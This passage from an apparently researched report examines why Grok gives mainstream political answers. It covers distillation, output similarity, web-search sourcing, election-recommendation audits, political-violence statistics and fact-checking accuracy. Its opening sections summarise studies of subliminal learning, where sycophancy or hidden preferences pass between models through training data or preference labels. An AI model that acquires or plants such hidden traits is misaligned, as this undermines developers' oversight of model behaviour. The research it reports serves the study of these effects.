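Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of the student model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, though in a far smaller model. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one of Nief's experiments, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when the experimenters left out the system prompt they had used in training. An effect this fragile is unlikely to explain why Grok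 gave mainstream answers across several products with different prompts.

It is more relevant to the example solutions that Grok 4.5 wrote for Grok 4.6, since successive versions may have more in common than Grok and ChatGPT. If the two versions share a base model, a habit could pass from one to the other even through solutions to programming problems.

#### Transfer through ratings

A model can also pass on preferences by choosing between answers it didn't write. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), an unbiased student model wrote five completions for each prompt, and a judge model told to love a certain animal judged which were better. Training the student on those choices could shift its preferences towards the judge's animal. If "validate" meant that xAI let OpenAI's models grade Grok's answers, this experiment is the closest to what Musk described, although it tested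 preferences about animals, not politics.

Selection can also pass traits between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies a method that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. It measures how strongly a teacher model favours the better answer in each pair, with and without an instruction that gives the teacher a trait such as sycophancy. The training set consists of the pairs for which the instruction increases that preference most. Several different student models became more sycophantic after training on these pairs than after training on a random selection. However, the experiment selected for the trait on purpose, whereas a company that used ChatGPT to filter out poor answers would at most do so by accident and much more weakly.

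### How alike the companies' models have become

Distillation is one reason chatbots from different companies might resemble each other, and several studies have found that they do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per model to open-ended questions and converted them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%.

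These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises the original study for having no human comparison and for using answers to different questions as its baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, so they will look more alike than answers to different questions even if they express opposite ideas. This matters for politics because essays for and against gun control, for example, use much of the same vocabulary.

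*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with human answers in 13 languages. In every language, the models' answers were more alike than those of different people. Average similarity was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model and 0.750 for answers from different models, so changing models still added some variety. The resemblance between models could come from copying, but it could also come from shared web text or similar post-training.

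Yang and colleagues tried to separate copying from convergence by ignoring behaviour that a task requires. To cancel a flight, for example, a model has to call the cancellation tool, but looking up the reservation again is optional. Agreement on optional steps is better evidence of a shared source. They compared 18 models from eight companies, not including xAI, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The habits of one version of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were nearly as close to Sonnet 4.5's as those of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 were. In a controlled experiment, distillation made a student model's habits more like its teacher's and less like another model's.

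The same reasoning applies to politics. Grok could have learned from textbooks and medical journals that vaccines don't cause autism, so its agreement with ChatGPT on that point isn't evidence of copying. A better test would use questions that OpenAI's models refuse or answer oddly but Claude and Gemini answer normally. If Grok shared many of those peculiarities, copying would be the most likely explanation. Grok's refusal that cited OpenAI's policy was one such peculiarity.

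### Does Grok resemble OpenAI's models?

The explanation predicts that Grok should resemble OpenAI's models in its wording and refusals as well as in its opinions. Sun and colleagues tested the wording. They collected 11,000 answers each from Grok-2, GPT-4o and three other chatbots, through the developer interfaces, and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each one. They also did this for each pair of models. Fewer errors mean that the two models are easier to tell apart:

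| Classifier errors | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-2 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Grok-2 was hardest to distinguish from GPT-4o, which fits the explanation. But DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude were also hardest to distinguish from GPT-4o, so GPT-4o may have had the most typical style. Grok-2 was still far from a copy, since the classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time.

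The researchers then left Grok out of the training data, added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the other models, and made the classifier assign each of Grok's answers to one of these five models. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. That figure is weaker evidence of distillation than it would suggest on its own, because the classifier had no option for "none of these", and when the researchers left out Claude or Gemini instead, it mostly assigned that model's answers to ChatGPT too.

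The method also can't establish which model copied which. It attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which came out months after GPT-4o and was trained on a lot of text generated by models.

Another reason for caution comes from *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, in which Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for distillation by comparing models' answers with GPT-4o's and by using adversarial prompts to make models misstate who had built them. They didn't test Grok, but they found few signs of distillation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose wording Sun's classifier had mistaken for ChatGPT's. A model can evidently sound like ChatGPT without much distillation from it. Lee and colleagues also found that base models misstated their identity more often than the assistants made from them. Web contamination could explain that, since a base model hasn't yet had the post-training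 in which a developer would teach it its own name.

More direct tests of distillation are starting to appear. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning. Their test detected every distilled suspect model at a 2% significance level. But the suspect models were versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, and an outsider would struggle to build realistic comparison models for Grok.

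Nobody appears to have checked whether Grok's refusals match OpenAI's more closely than other companies' do. Sun and colleagues used general prompts, so their results provide little evidence about refusals or political opinions.

Grok's opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's models at first and diverged later. Rozado's test placed Grok-1 close to ChatGPT in December 2023, the month of the policy message, but in the Washington Post's test of June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave purely left-leaning answers half as often as GPT-5.5. The gap doesn't contradict Musk's testimony, because xAI may have distilled an older OpenAI model with different habits. But it does mean that learning from OpenAI's models didn't make Grok share their politics permanently.

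Distillation probably contributed to Grok's mainstream answers, mostly in the early versions and mostly through hedges, refusals and phrasing. It is a weak explanation for why Grok stated facts that Musk disputed. Without ChatGPT answers in its training data, Grok would still have been trained on the scientific papers and news reports that ChatGPT learned from, and it would probably have given the same answer about vaccines.

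## Which sources Grok finds when it searches

Many of the events people ask Grok about happen months after its training ends, so it has to search for answers. For a question about yesterday's shooting or a Senate race in its last week, much of what it finds will come from established newsrooms, since few other organisations send reporters. Grok would find the same pages even if xAI had trained it only on text that Musk approved of. Live search could therefore produce mainstream answers regardless of training, and could help explain why they persisted from one version to the next.

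### From question to citation

Whether the model searches depends on the text it generates first. This is either the start of an answer or a search request in a fixed format, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. If the model doesn't search, it answers from what it learned in training. Searching on some topics but not others can therefore affect the politics of its answers before it reads any pages.

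If Grok searches, it writes its own query. For the question about political violence that led to Musk's complaint in June 2025, a query like "deaths from political violence by ideology" would probably bring up academic datasets and government reports, while "left-wing riots property damage" would bring up different pages about the same dispute. The user's wording also influences the query, so a second search could explain why Grok cited different sources when another user in that thread asked whether it agreed with Musk.

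A search engine then ranks the pages, generally favouring sites that many others link to. This tends to help large news organisations, but a newcomer can do well too. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the midterm elections. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides, but by the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

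The model picks a few pages to use from the ranked results. Its training influences this choice too, because a model learns from both web text and ratings which outlets people treat as reliable.

Finally, the model writes the answer, and it can slant that answer through what it emphasises, even if the sources stay the same. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attributed the shift to what the answers emphasised.

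Small biases at several steps can combine into a large one. As an invented example, suppose that the web has equal numbers of relevant pages from the established press and from conservative sites, and that the query, the ranking and the selection each favour the press by a factor of 1.5. The odds that a chosen page comes from the press are then 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. If the model picks five pages for each answer independently at those odds, about 27% of its answers will use no conservative site. xAI would have to correct all three steps to restore the balance.

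### Musk's complaints about sources

Musk's complaint that Grok's sourcing was "terrible" is about which sources it selects, whereas his remarks about "woke nonsense" on the internet are about its training. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he objected to Grok's use of Media Matters and Rolling Stone, a music magazine that also covers politics.

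When a campaign group such as Media Matters writes about a speech or a court case, a chatbot with web access can often find the transcript or the filing, and should prefer it to the group's account. But if Grok stopped using Media Matters, it might rely more on Reuters, which would do little to satisfy Musk.

Excluding the two outlets would probably have changed few of Grok's conclusions. If eight of ten search results make the same claim and one of those eight is from Media Matters, removing it leaves seven. Exclusion would matter mainly where one of these outlets was the only source for a claim, which is also where Musk's objection is strongest. It would not affect claims that Grok had learned in training and merely attributed to an outlet.

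xAI tried something broader in July 2025, when it instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. More than a year later, Grok was still citing the established press heavily.

### What Grok cited on the Senate races

In *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), the research group Free Systems tracked the searches of five leading models in the 18 days before the midterms, from 17 October to 3 November 2026. Grok 4.7 was then xAI's newest model. Every day the researchers asked each model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, and they recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model, race and day. The question was open-ended, so each model had to work out what a voter would need to know.

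Grok looked up the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news sources.

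Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. GPT's most-used outlet was the Associated Press, Gemini's was PBS and Claude's was Yahoo, which republishes articles from other publishers. Grok's result is awkward for Musk because the New York Times is a clear example of legacy media. It also suggests that xAI had not simply blocked such outlets from Grok's search results.

The New York Times ranked first among news outlets, but it may have supplied only a small share of Grok's information if the other citations were spread over hundreds of sites. The newspaper also charges for most of its articles, so Grok may sometimes have had only a headline and a summary.

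When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than 10% of their sources. This is evidence against the idea that all chatbots sound alike because they draw on the same few pages. They may still be getting the same facts, because dozens of sites may carry one Associated Press report, and two models that cite different copies of it share no source by this measure.

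### What Grok cited when it had to choose a candidate

A study published three weeks earlier gives a very different picture of what Grok reads. Convovo, a design and research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 21 October through their developer interfaces, with web search switched on. For each race, the researchers asked the model whom to vote for, required it to give one name, and told it not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, which TechCrunch reported.

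Those percentages leave out refusals and independents. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's published data for the main sample of 479 races, each of which the researchers put to each model three times:

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Independent or other candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
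| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok recommended the Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 75%. Both leans are still very large, and they persisted even where the recommended party was weak. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

The models found different sources before they chose. Grok's search results included X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. They also included nonpartisan reference sites such as Ballotpedia, OpenSecrets and VoteSmart. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and the last three have content deals with OpenAI. Commercial agreements may therefore affect which sources a chatbot uses, even if nobody had a political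 aim.

GPT and Grok also searched for different issues, with GPT more likely to look up the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok more likely to look up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Voters who judge candidates mainly on crime and immigration tend to choose a different party from those who judge them on healthcare and abortion, even if everything they read is accurate. GPT also searched more often for the Democrat and sometimes didn't search for the Republican at all, whereas Grok was more likely to look up both candidates.

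#### With search switched off

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races without web access. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, picked the Republican in one and declined in five. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, but that for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that decides.

If Grok had kept the lean it showed with search on, the chance of it picking the Democrat in all three races would be less than one in a thousand. That supports Parikh, but the three races may have been unusual. With search on, Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat if the Republican faced a controversy, such as claims of sexual harassment, and it might have learned of such a case in training.

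The refusals are harder to interpret. A model that refuses may have no preference, or it may have one but not state it because it lacks current information. Convovo also ran all 479 races without search, and 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, compared with 43 for GPT. But besides turning off search, the researchers also added the candidates' names and parties to the question, which they hadn't done in the main test. The new wording may have caused some of Grok's refusals.

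Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could neither see nor remove. Parikh said these might be "hidden instructions". Some of the tokens may only have covered how to use the search tool, but they could also have included instructions to prefer certain sources. If so, xAI would be partly responsible for the search pattern that Parikh blames.

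A more direct test would give Grok the pages that GPT had found and GPT the pages that Grok had found. The sources would be responsible if the recommendations changed with the pages, and would have little effect if each model's recommendations stayed the same. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for support for leanings they already had. GPT's results without search fit that explanation better than Grok's do.

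OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and said this doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is fair when it comes to ordinary voters, and it also applies to Grok on X. It matters less for comparing sources, because both models received the same question through the same kind of access.

### Why Grok read different sources in the two studies

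Within the same few weeks, Miyazaki and Thompson found that Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet, and another team found that it consulted a Christian conservative voter guide in two out of five answers. Both findings can be right, partly because Miyazaki and Thompson ranked only news outlets, which excluded the voter guide.

The questions also differed. An open question about a Senate race can be answered with a description from a newspaper, but "Who should I vote for?" calls for a recommendation, which most news reports don't make. The pages that do recommend candidates come largely from campaign groups, churches and party activists, so a search engine that only matches pages to the query will return more of them. Forcing a choice may therefore have led Grok to more partisan sources, even without any preference of its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because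 GPT answered the same question using Wikipedia and the Associated Press.

The races also differed. Convovo's sample covered races for Congress and governor, so most were for seats in the House of Representatives. National newspapers cover Senate contests closely, but many House races get little national coverage, so voter guides and posts on X can make up more of what Grok finds.

The same Grok model can draw on the New York Times for one question and Turning Point Action for another, depending on how the question is worded and which sources are available. Its answers don't rely on a fixed list of outlets.

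### Which pages are free to read

Publishers also affect what a chatbot finds, because they can block the software that AI companies use to fetch pages. Miyazaki and Hall studied the consequences in Japan's February 2026 Lower House election in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026). They invented voters who differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a city. Most also held a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. In the week up to election day, the researchers had five models search for current information and recommend one of 11 parties, using 36,300 profiles in all. Two of the five were versions of Grok 4.1 Fast on the developer interface, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X.

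When the imaginary voter held a left-leaning opinion, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions. With the version of Grok that searched X, opposition to amending the constitution raised the party's share of recommendations by 98 percentage points compared with voters who stated no opinion. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this pattern to the party keeping its website and newspaper, Akahata, open to everyone while major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. When asked, the models often classed Akahata as news media. Miyazaki and Hall accept that this isn't clearly a mistake, since Akahata looks like any other news site.

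The explanation fits GPT-5 Mini well but Grok less well. Party sites were the largest category of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers in 13%. National newspapers were the largest category in 48% of answers from Grok's web-only version and 41% from its other version, and both versions linked to the business newspaper Nikkei more often than to the Communist Party's site. Yet Grok recommended the Communists to left-leaning voters at least as readily as the other models did. The party's open website may have contributed, but the models may also have learned from their training text that the Communists are the best-known opponents of amending the constitution.

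Citation counts are also an imperfect record of what a model has read, because they depend partly on how often it includes links. Both versions of Grok included links in every answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had web search, included them in only 0.1% of its answers.

The version of Grok that included X linked to X more than to any other site, yet no party's overall share of recommendations differed by more than 1.9 percentage points from the version without X, and the net shift was slightly to the left. This large change in sources had little effect, probably because the voter's stated opinion had already determined most of the answers. Where the voter stated no opinion, the governing Liberal Democratic Party's share was 49.8% without X and 40.7% with it. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, with about 300 answers from each version. Sources seem to matter more when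 the user tells the model less, as in Convovo's test.

Miyazaki and Hall warn that stricter blocking would cut AI search off from the newspapers Grok cited most and leave it with party sites and social media. If American publishers also tightened their blocking, Grok's answers could become less mainstream without any decision by Musk.

### Mainstream answers that don't depend on search

Search is the most likely source of mainstream content in Grok's answers about recent events. It probably explains much of the July 2025 answer on threats to Western civilisation. It also helps explain why xAI's guidelines for tutors had so little effect on factual answers. A tutor can teach Grok not to preach, but when Grok summarises a Reuters report, the facts in its answer still come from Reuters.

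The sources Grok finds are a poor explanation for answers that need no current information, such as Grok-1's responses to the Political Compass Test or its answer about vaccines and autism. When Grok answers these without searching, the cause must be its training or system prompt.

Search does not necessarily make a model more mainstream. In Convovo's test, Grok 4.7 was cautious without the web and strongly Republican with it. The effect of search depends on the pages available and on the model's queries, which it learned to write in training.

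## Whether the mainstream answers were also the accurate ones

Any training process that rewards accuracy will make a chatbot agree with established sources wherever those sources are right. If a medical journal and the Associated Press have both reported something correctly, a model that gets it right will give the same answer, whatever its political leaning. Some of Musk's complaints may therefore have been about correct answers.

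Even a model that copies nobody will usually agree with the established view in a well-studied field. Suppose established sources are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and a model that was not trained on them is right on 90% and makes its mistakes independently. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. If the sources were right only 60% of the time, agreement would fall to 58%.

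A model that simply repeated those sources would be wrong only on the 5% of questions where they are wrong. It would be more accurate than the independent model, so training that rewarded only correct answers would favour it. Musk could then be right that Grok parrots established media even if its answers are mostly true, and xAI could have caused the parroting by training Grok to give true answers.

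Accuracy can't explain answers to questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, because nothing a model could look up would settle them. Many political questions mix fact and value. For example, whether arson at an empty car dealership makes a movement "violent" depends partly on a judgement about what the word should cover.

### Political violence since 2016

Grok said in June 2025 that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016, and Musk called that "objectively false". The count that best fits the question comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank that Grok cited later in the thread. Its *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), by Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe, uses a dataset of 750 terrorist attacks and plots from January 1994 to 4 July 2025. In the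 last decade of that period, right-wing attackers killed 112 people and left-wing attackers killed 13. Jihadists, who were not part of the question, killed 82. There were 41 left-wing incidents from 2016 onwards, while right-wing incidents averaged about 20 a year, or roughly 180 from 2016 to 2024.

Grok's figures from that thread don't match this dataset, perhaps because Grok repeated an older count with different rules. Both show more right-wing killings than left-wing ones, but Grok's ratio was lower, at 4.8 to 1 compared with 8.6 to 1 in the dataset.

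Other organisations use different periods and definitions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts only premeditated killings since 1975 that had a political, religious or social aim. It also quotes figures from the National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department. JURIST's *All 2022 extremist-related murders committed by ‘right-wing’ individuals, Anti-Defamation League finds* (2023) gives percentages from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism.

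| Count | Period | Right-wing killings | Left-wing killings | Right-wing killings per left-wing one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | 2016 to mid-2025 | 112 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Cato, all attacks | 1975–2025 | 363 | 68 | 5.3 |
| Cato, without the two deadliest attacks | 1975–2025 | 195 | 68 | 2.9 |
| Cato, without the two deadliest attacks | Since 2008 | About 146 | About 42 | 3.5 |
| National Institute of Justice | Since 1990 | 520 | 78 | 6.7 |
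| ADL | Ten years to 2022 | 75% of the total | 4% of the total | About 19 |

The right is ahead in every row, by ratios ranging from about three to one to 19 to one. Much of the variation within Cato's data comes from the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. Leaving it out nearly halves the right-wing total. If the question had covered all ideologies, the answer would have depended on whether 11 September 2001 was counted. Islamists committed 87% of the killings since 1975, but without that day their share falls to 23% and the right's rises to 61%.

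The comparison also depends on the start date. Cato divides the 51 years it covers into 17 three-year periods. Right-wing killers were the deadliest group in eight of them and left-wing killers in three, so someone could make either side look worse by choosing the period carefully.

Definitions of motive affect the counts more subtly. Cato leaves out killings by extremists who had some other motive. In 2010, for example, two "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority, shot two police officers dead during a traffic stop, and Cato doesn't count those deaths. The ADL counts "extremist-related" killings, which seems to be a broader category. It linked all 13 such killings in 2024 to the right, and some of them involved sovereign citizens. This difference probably accounts for part of the ADL's very high ratio. Cato also leaves out the man who killed 26 people in a Texas church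 in 2017. He had posted anti-Christian messages, but his target was his estranged wife's family. Ignoring the family dispute and classing him as left-wing would raise Cato's left-wing total from 68 to 94.

Even under assumptions very generous to Musk's conclusion, the right has more killings and more incidents than the left. CSIS counted 13 left-wing killings. Its data ended before the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, and it classed the killing of two Israeli embassy staff as ethnonationalist. Adding these three deaths and all 19 of the most prominent homicides in the 2020 riots brings the left's total to 35, although Cato found that most of the dead in the riots were looters or victims of ordinary crime. The right still has 89 killings, two and a half times as many, even without its deadliest attack of the period, the El Paso shooting, which killed 23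 people. CSIS also excluded more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and facilities in early 2025 as vandalism. Adding those and three attacks over Israel and Gaza brings the left to about 65 incidents, compared with roughly 180 for the right.

#### The reversal in 2025

Byman and McCabe did find a reversal in the first half of 2025, with five left-wing incidents and one right-wing one. It was the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones. But the one right-wing attack killed two people, the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, while the five left-wing incidents killed nobody. Even for those six months, which side was more violent depends on whether you count attacks or deaths.

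Other researchers doubted that five cases could show a trend. Amy Cooter of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism said in OPB's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025) that five is "a really low case number". Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) objects that CSIS didn't explain its exclusions. One missing case is that of a teenager from neo-Nazi online communities, accused of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. One of the article's authors helped produce another dataset, which lists 154 plots and attacks in the same six months. At least 20 targeted immigration enforcement and 13 targeted protesters. With so few cases in the CSIS count, including or excluding a few different ones could put the right back in the lead.

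Later data support a small rise. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, found that incidents tied to traditionally left-wing causes rose from two in 2024 to seven in 2025. Those seven made up about 9% of all the incidents it counted. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* draws on the profiles of 556 far-left individuals and concludes that neither a simple surge nor a simple decline describes the evidence.

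Grok's main claim about deaths is correct by all these counts, and its claim about frequency is correct for the period the user asked about. It was also right that left-wing violence was rising. Its remark that the left often aimed at property is fair, since 20 of 35 left-wing attacks used arson or incendiary devices. But it left out that most of the people left-wing attackers killed were police officers. Its exact figures were unreliable.

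Musk was wrong to call Grok's answer "objectively false", on both frequency and deaths. He could have made a narrower case that left-wing attacks had outnumbered right-wing ones that spring and that the standard counts exclude attacks on his own company. "Parroting legacy media" was also a poor description, because Grok had cited government sources too, such as the Department of Homeland Security, as Gold notes.

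### Grok as a fact-checker on X

X users ask Grok "is this true?" so often that researchers can study many of its verdicts instead of relying on one disputed answer. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 100 posts. Grok's account on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok on the developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

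*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. If professionals disagree about two posts in five, even a model that was always right would disagree with some of them. The results are good evidence that Grok's judgements resembled those of professional fact-checkers, which is what Musk disliked. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the philosopher Dan Williams used the study to argue that Grok had ended up agreeing with the experts despite xAI's efforts.

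Both chatbots were also more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. The chatbots could be biased, or Republicans on X could be posting more falsehoods. Professional fact-checkers can't settle the question, since many conservatives consider them biased.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided this problem by using Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections and rate each other's. A note is rated "helpful" only if users who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Users proposed 218,382 English-language notes between January 2023 and June 2024, and 60% were on Republicans' posts. Among the 19,569 notes rated helpful, the share was 70%. If partisan Democrats had caused the imbalance, requiring approval from both sides should have shrunk it,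 but it grew. Posting volume doesn't explain the imbalance either, because Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample.

Community Notes measure agreement across camps, which isn't the same as truth, and they cover only posts that somebody chose to annotate. Still, they provide the best available reason to think that Grok's harsher verdicts on Republican posts reflect the posts themselves. Musk can't easily dismiss this evidence, because he favoured Community Notes over professional fact-checkers.

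Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and found that when Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, so it doesn't simply doubt whatever people ask about. They also checked a sample of the posts with Perplexity, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two models can easily share a mistake. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that models converge on one view of reality because their developers train them in the same way on very similar text.

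Grok does worse when the facts are still unclear. DFRLab published *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) in the same month as Musk's complaint about political violence. Users were asking Grok about the war while AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled clips from other wars spread on X.

### How accurate Grok is in general

Grok isn't unusually accurate, which it should be if accuracy were the whole explanation for its mainstream answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit ISD published in September, tested six models on 15 ordinary voters' questions about each of ten US states, with web search switched on. It compared the answers with official state sources. Five of the models, including Grok 4.3, answered through developer interfaces.

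| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

With 150 questions per model, the margin of error on Grok's score is about ±8 percentage points, so the bottom four models are practically tied. GPT-5.5's lead over Grok is much too large to be due to chance. An answer could miss the top grade by omitting a deadline or a required document, so many of the failed answers were incomplete rather than false.

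The researchers also asked each model five leading questions per state that assumed a false or misleading claim, such as one about voting by noncitizens. All six models usually rejected the claims, and none endorsed them in more than two of 50 answers (4%). Grok was much better at rejecting well-known election myths than at explaining how to vote in Ohio. Many websites have corrected the myths, whereas a county's rules on postal ballots may appear on only one official page. Grok's accuracy seems to depend on how often other people have published the right answer, so it is hard to separate accuracy from imitation here.

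Two other tests from 2026 gave Grok very different scores. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February. Grok 4 got 95.0% right, just behind Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, Grok answered 70% correctly, compared with 19% for GPT-5. In May, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reported that 43% of Grok's answers about news and current affairs contained at least one factual error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. Grok's error rate on election questions was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

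Both results can be true because a multiple-choice answer contains one claim and a written answer contains many. If a written answer makes 20 separate claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

Forum AI also found no simple link between accuracy and politics. Grok and Claude had similar error rates, but among answers that failed the neutrality test, Grok's leaned right four times as often as left, while Claude's leaned left 13 times as often as right. Grok took the right-wing side both when a prompt said that voter ID laws protect democracy and when another said that they threaten it. The judges were AI models that agreed with a bipartisan panel of experts 86% of the time, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

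### When the consensus is wrong

Musk's distrust of established media has some basis, because they have been wrong together on some very important questions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, leading American newspapers repeatedly reported that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors found no stockpiles, and in 2004 the New York Times admitted that its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to the claim that scientists had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because more experts had come to dispute the assertion that nobody could have engineered the virus. PolitiFact was wrong to be so certain, since the origin of the virus is still unsettled.

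A chatbot trained on the best sources of the time would have confidently repeated both mistakes. Seeing the same claims in many outlets didn't help readers spot the errors, because many of those outlets relied on the same intelligence officials or the same few virologists. If 50 newspapers repeat one official's claim, it appears 50 times in a model's training data, but the evidence is still only that official's word.

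Fact-checkers also choose what to check. Wack and Warren cite research showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes, another fact-checking site, gave a verdict of true or mostly true. Choosing doubtful claims is sensible for a newsroom, but it makes the archive a poor guide to which party makes more false claims. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. If fact-checkers write up 60 of the Republican falsehoods and 20 of the Democratic ones, the archive will contain three times as many Republican falsehoods, although both parties made the same number. A model that learned from the archive could acquire a slant even if every article was correct.

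Using established sources to measure accuracy is also circular. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models, not including Grok, had to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. A model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken rating would be marked wrong, and a model with web search might find PolitiFact's own article and copy the verdict. Similarly, the Stanford test in which Grok scored 95% took its correct answers from BBC reports, and 28.5% of Grok's responses linked to the BBC. In the opening example, if the established sources supplied the answer key, the parrot would score 100% and the independent model only 86%, although the independent model was right 90% of the time. A company that trained on such scores would favor models that repeat established sources, including their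 errors.

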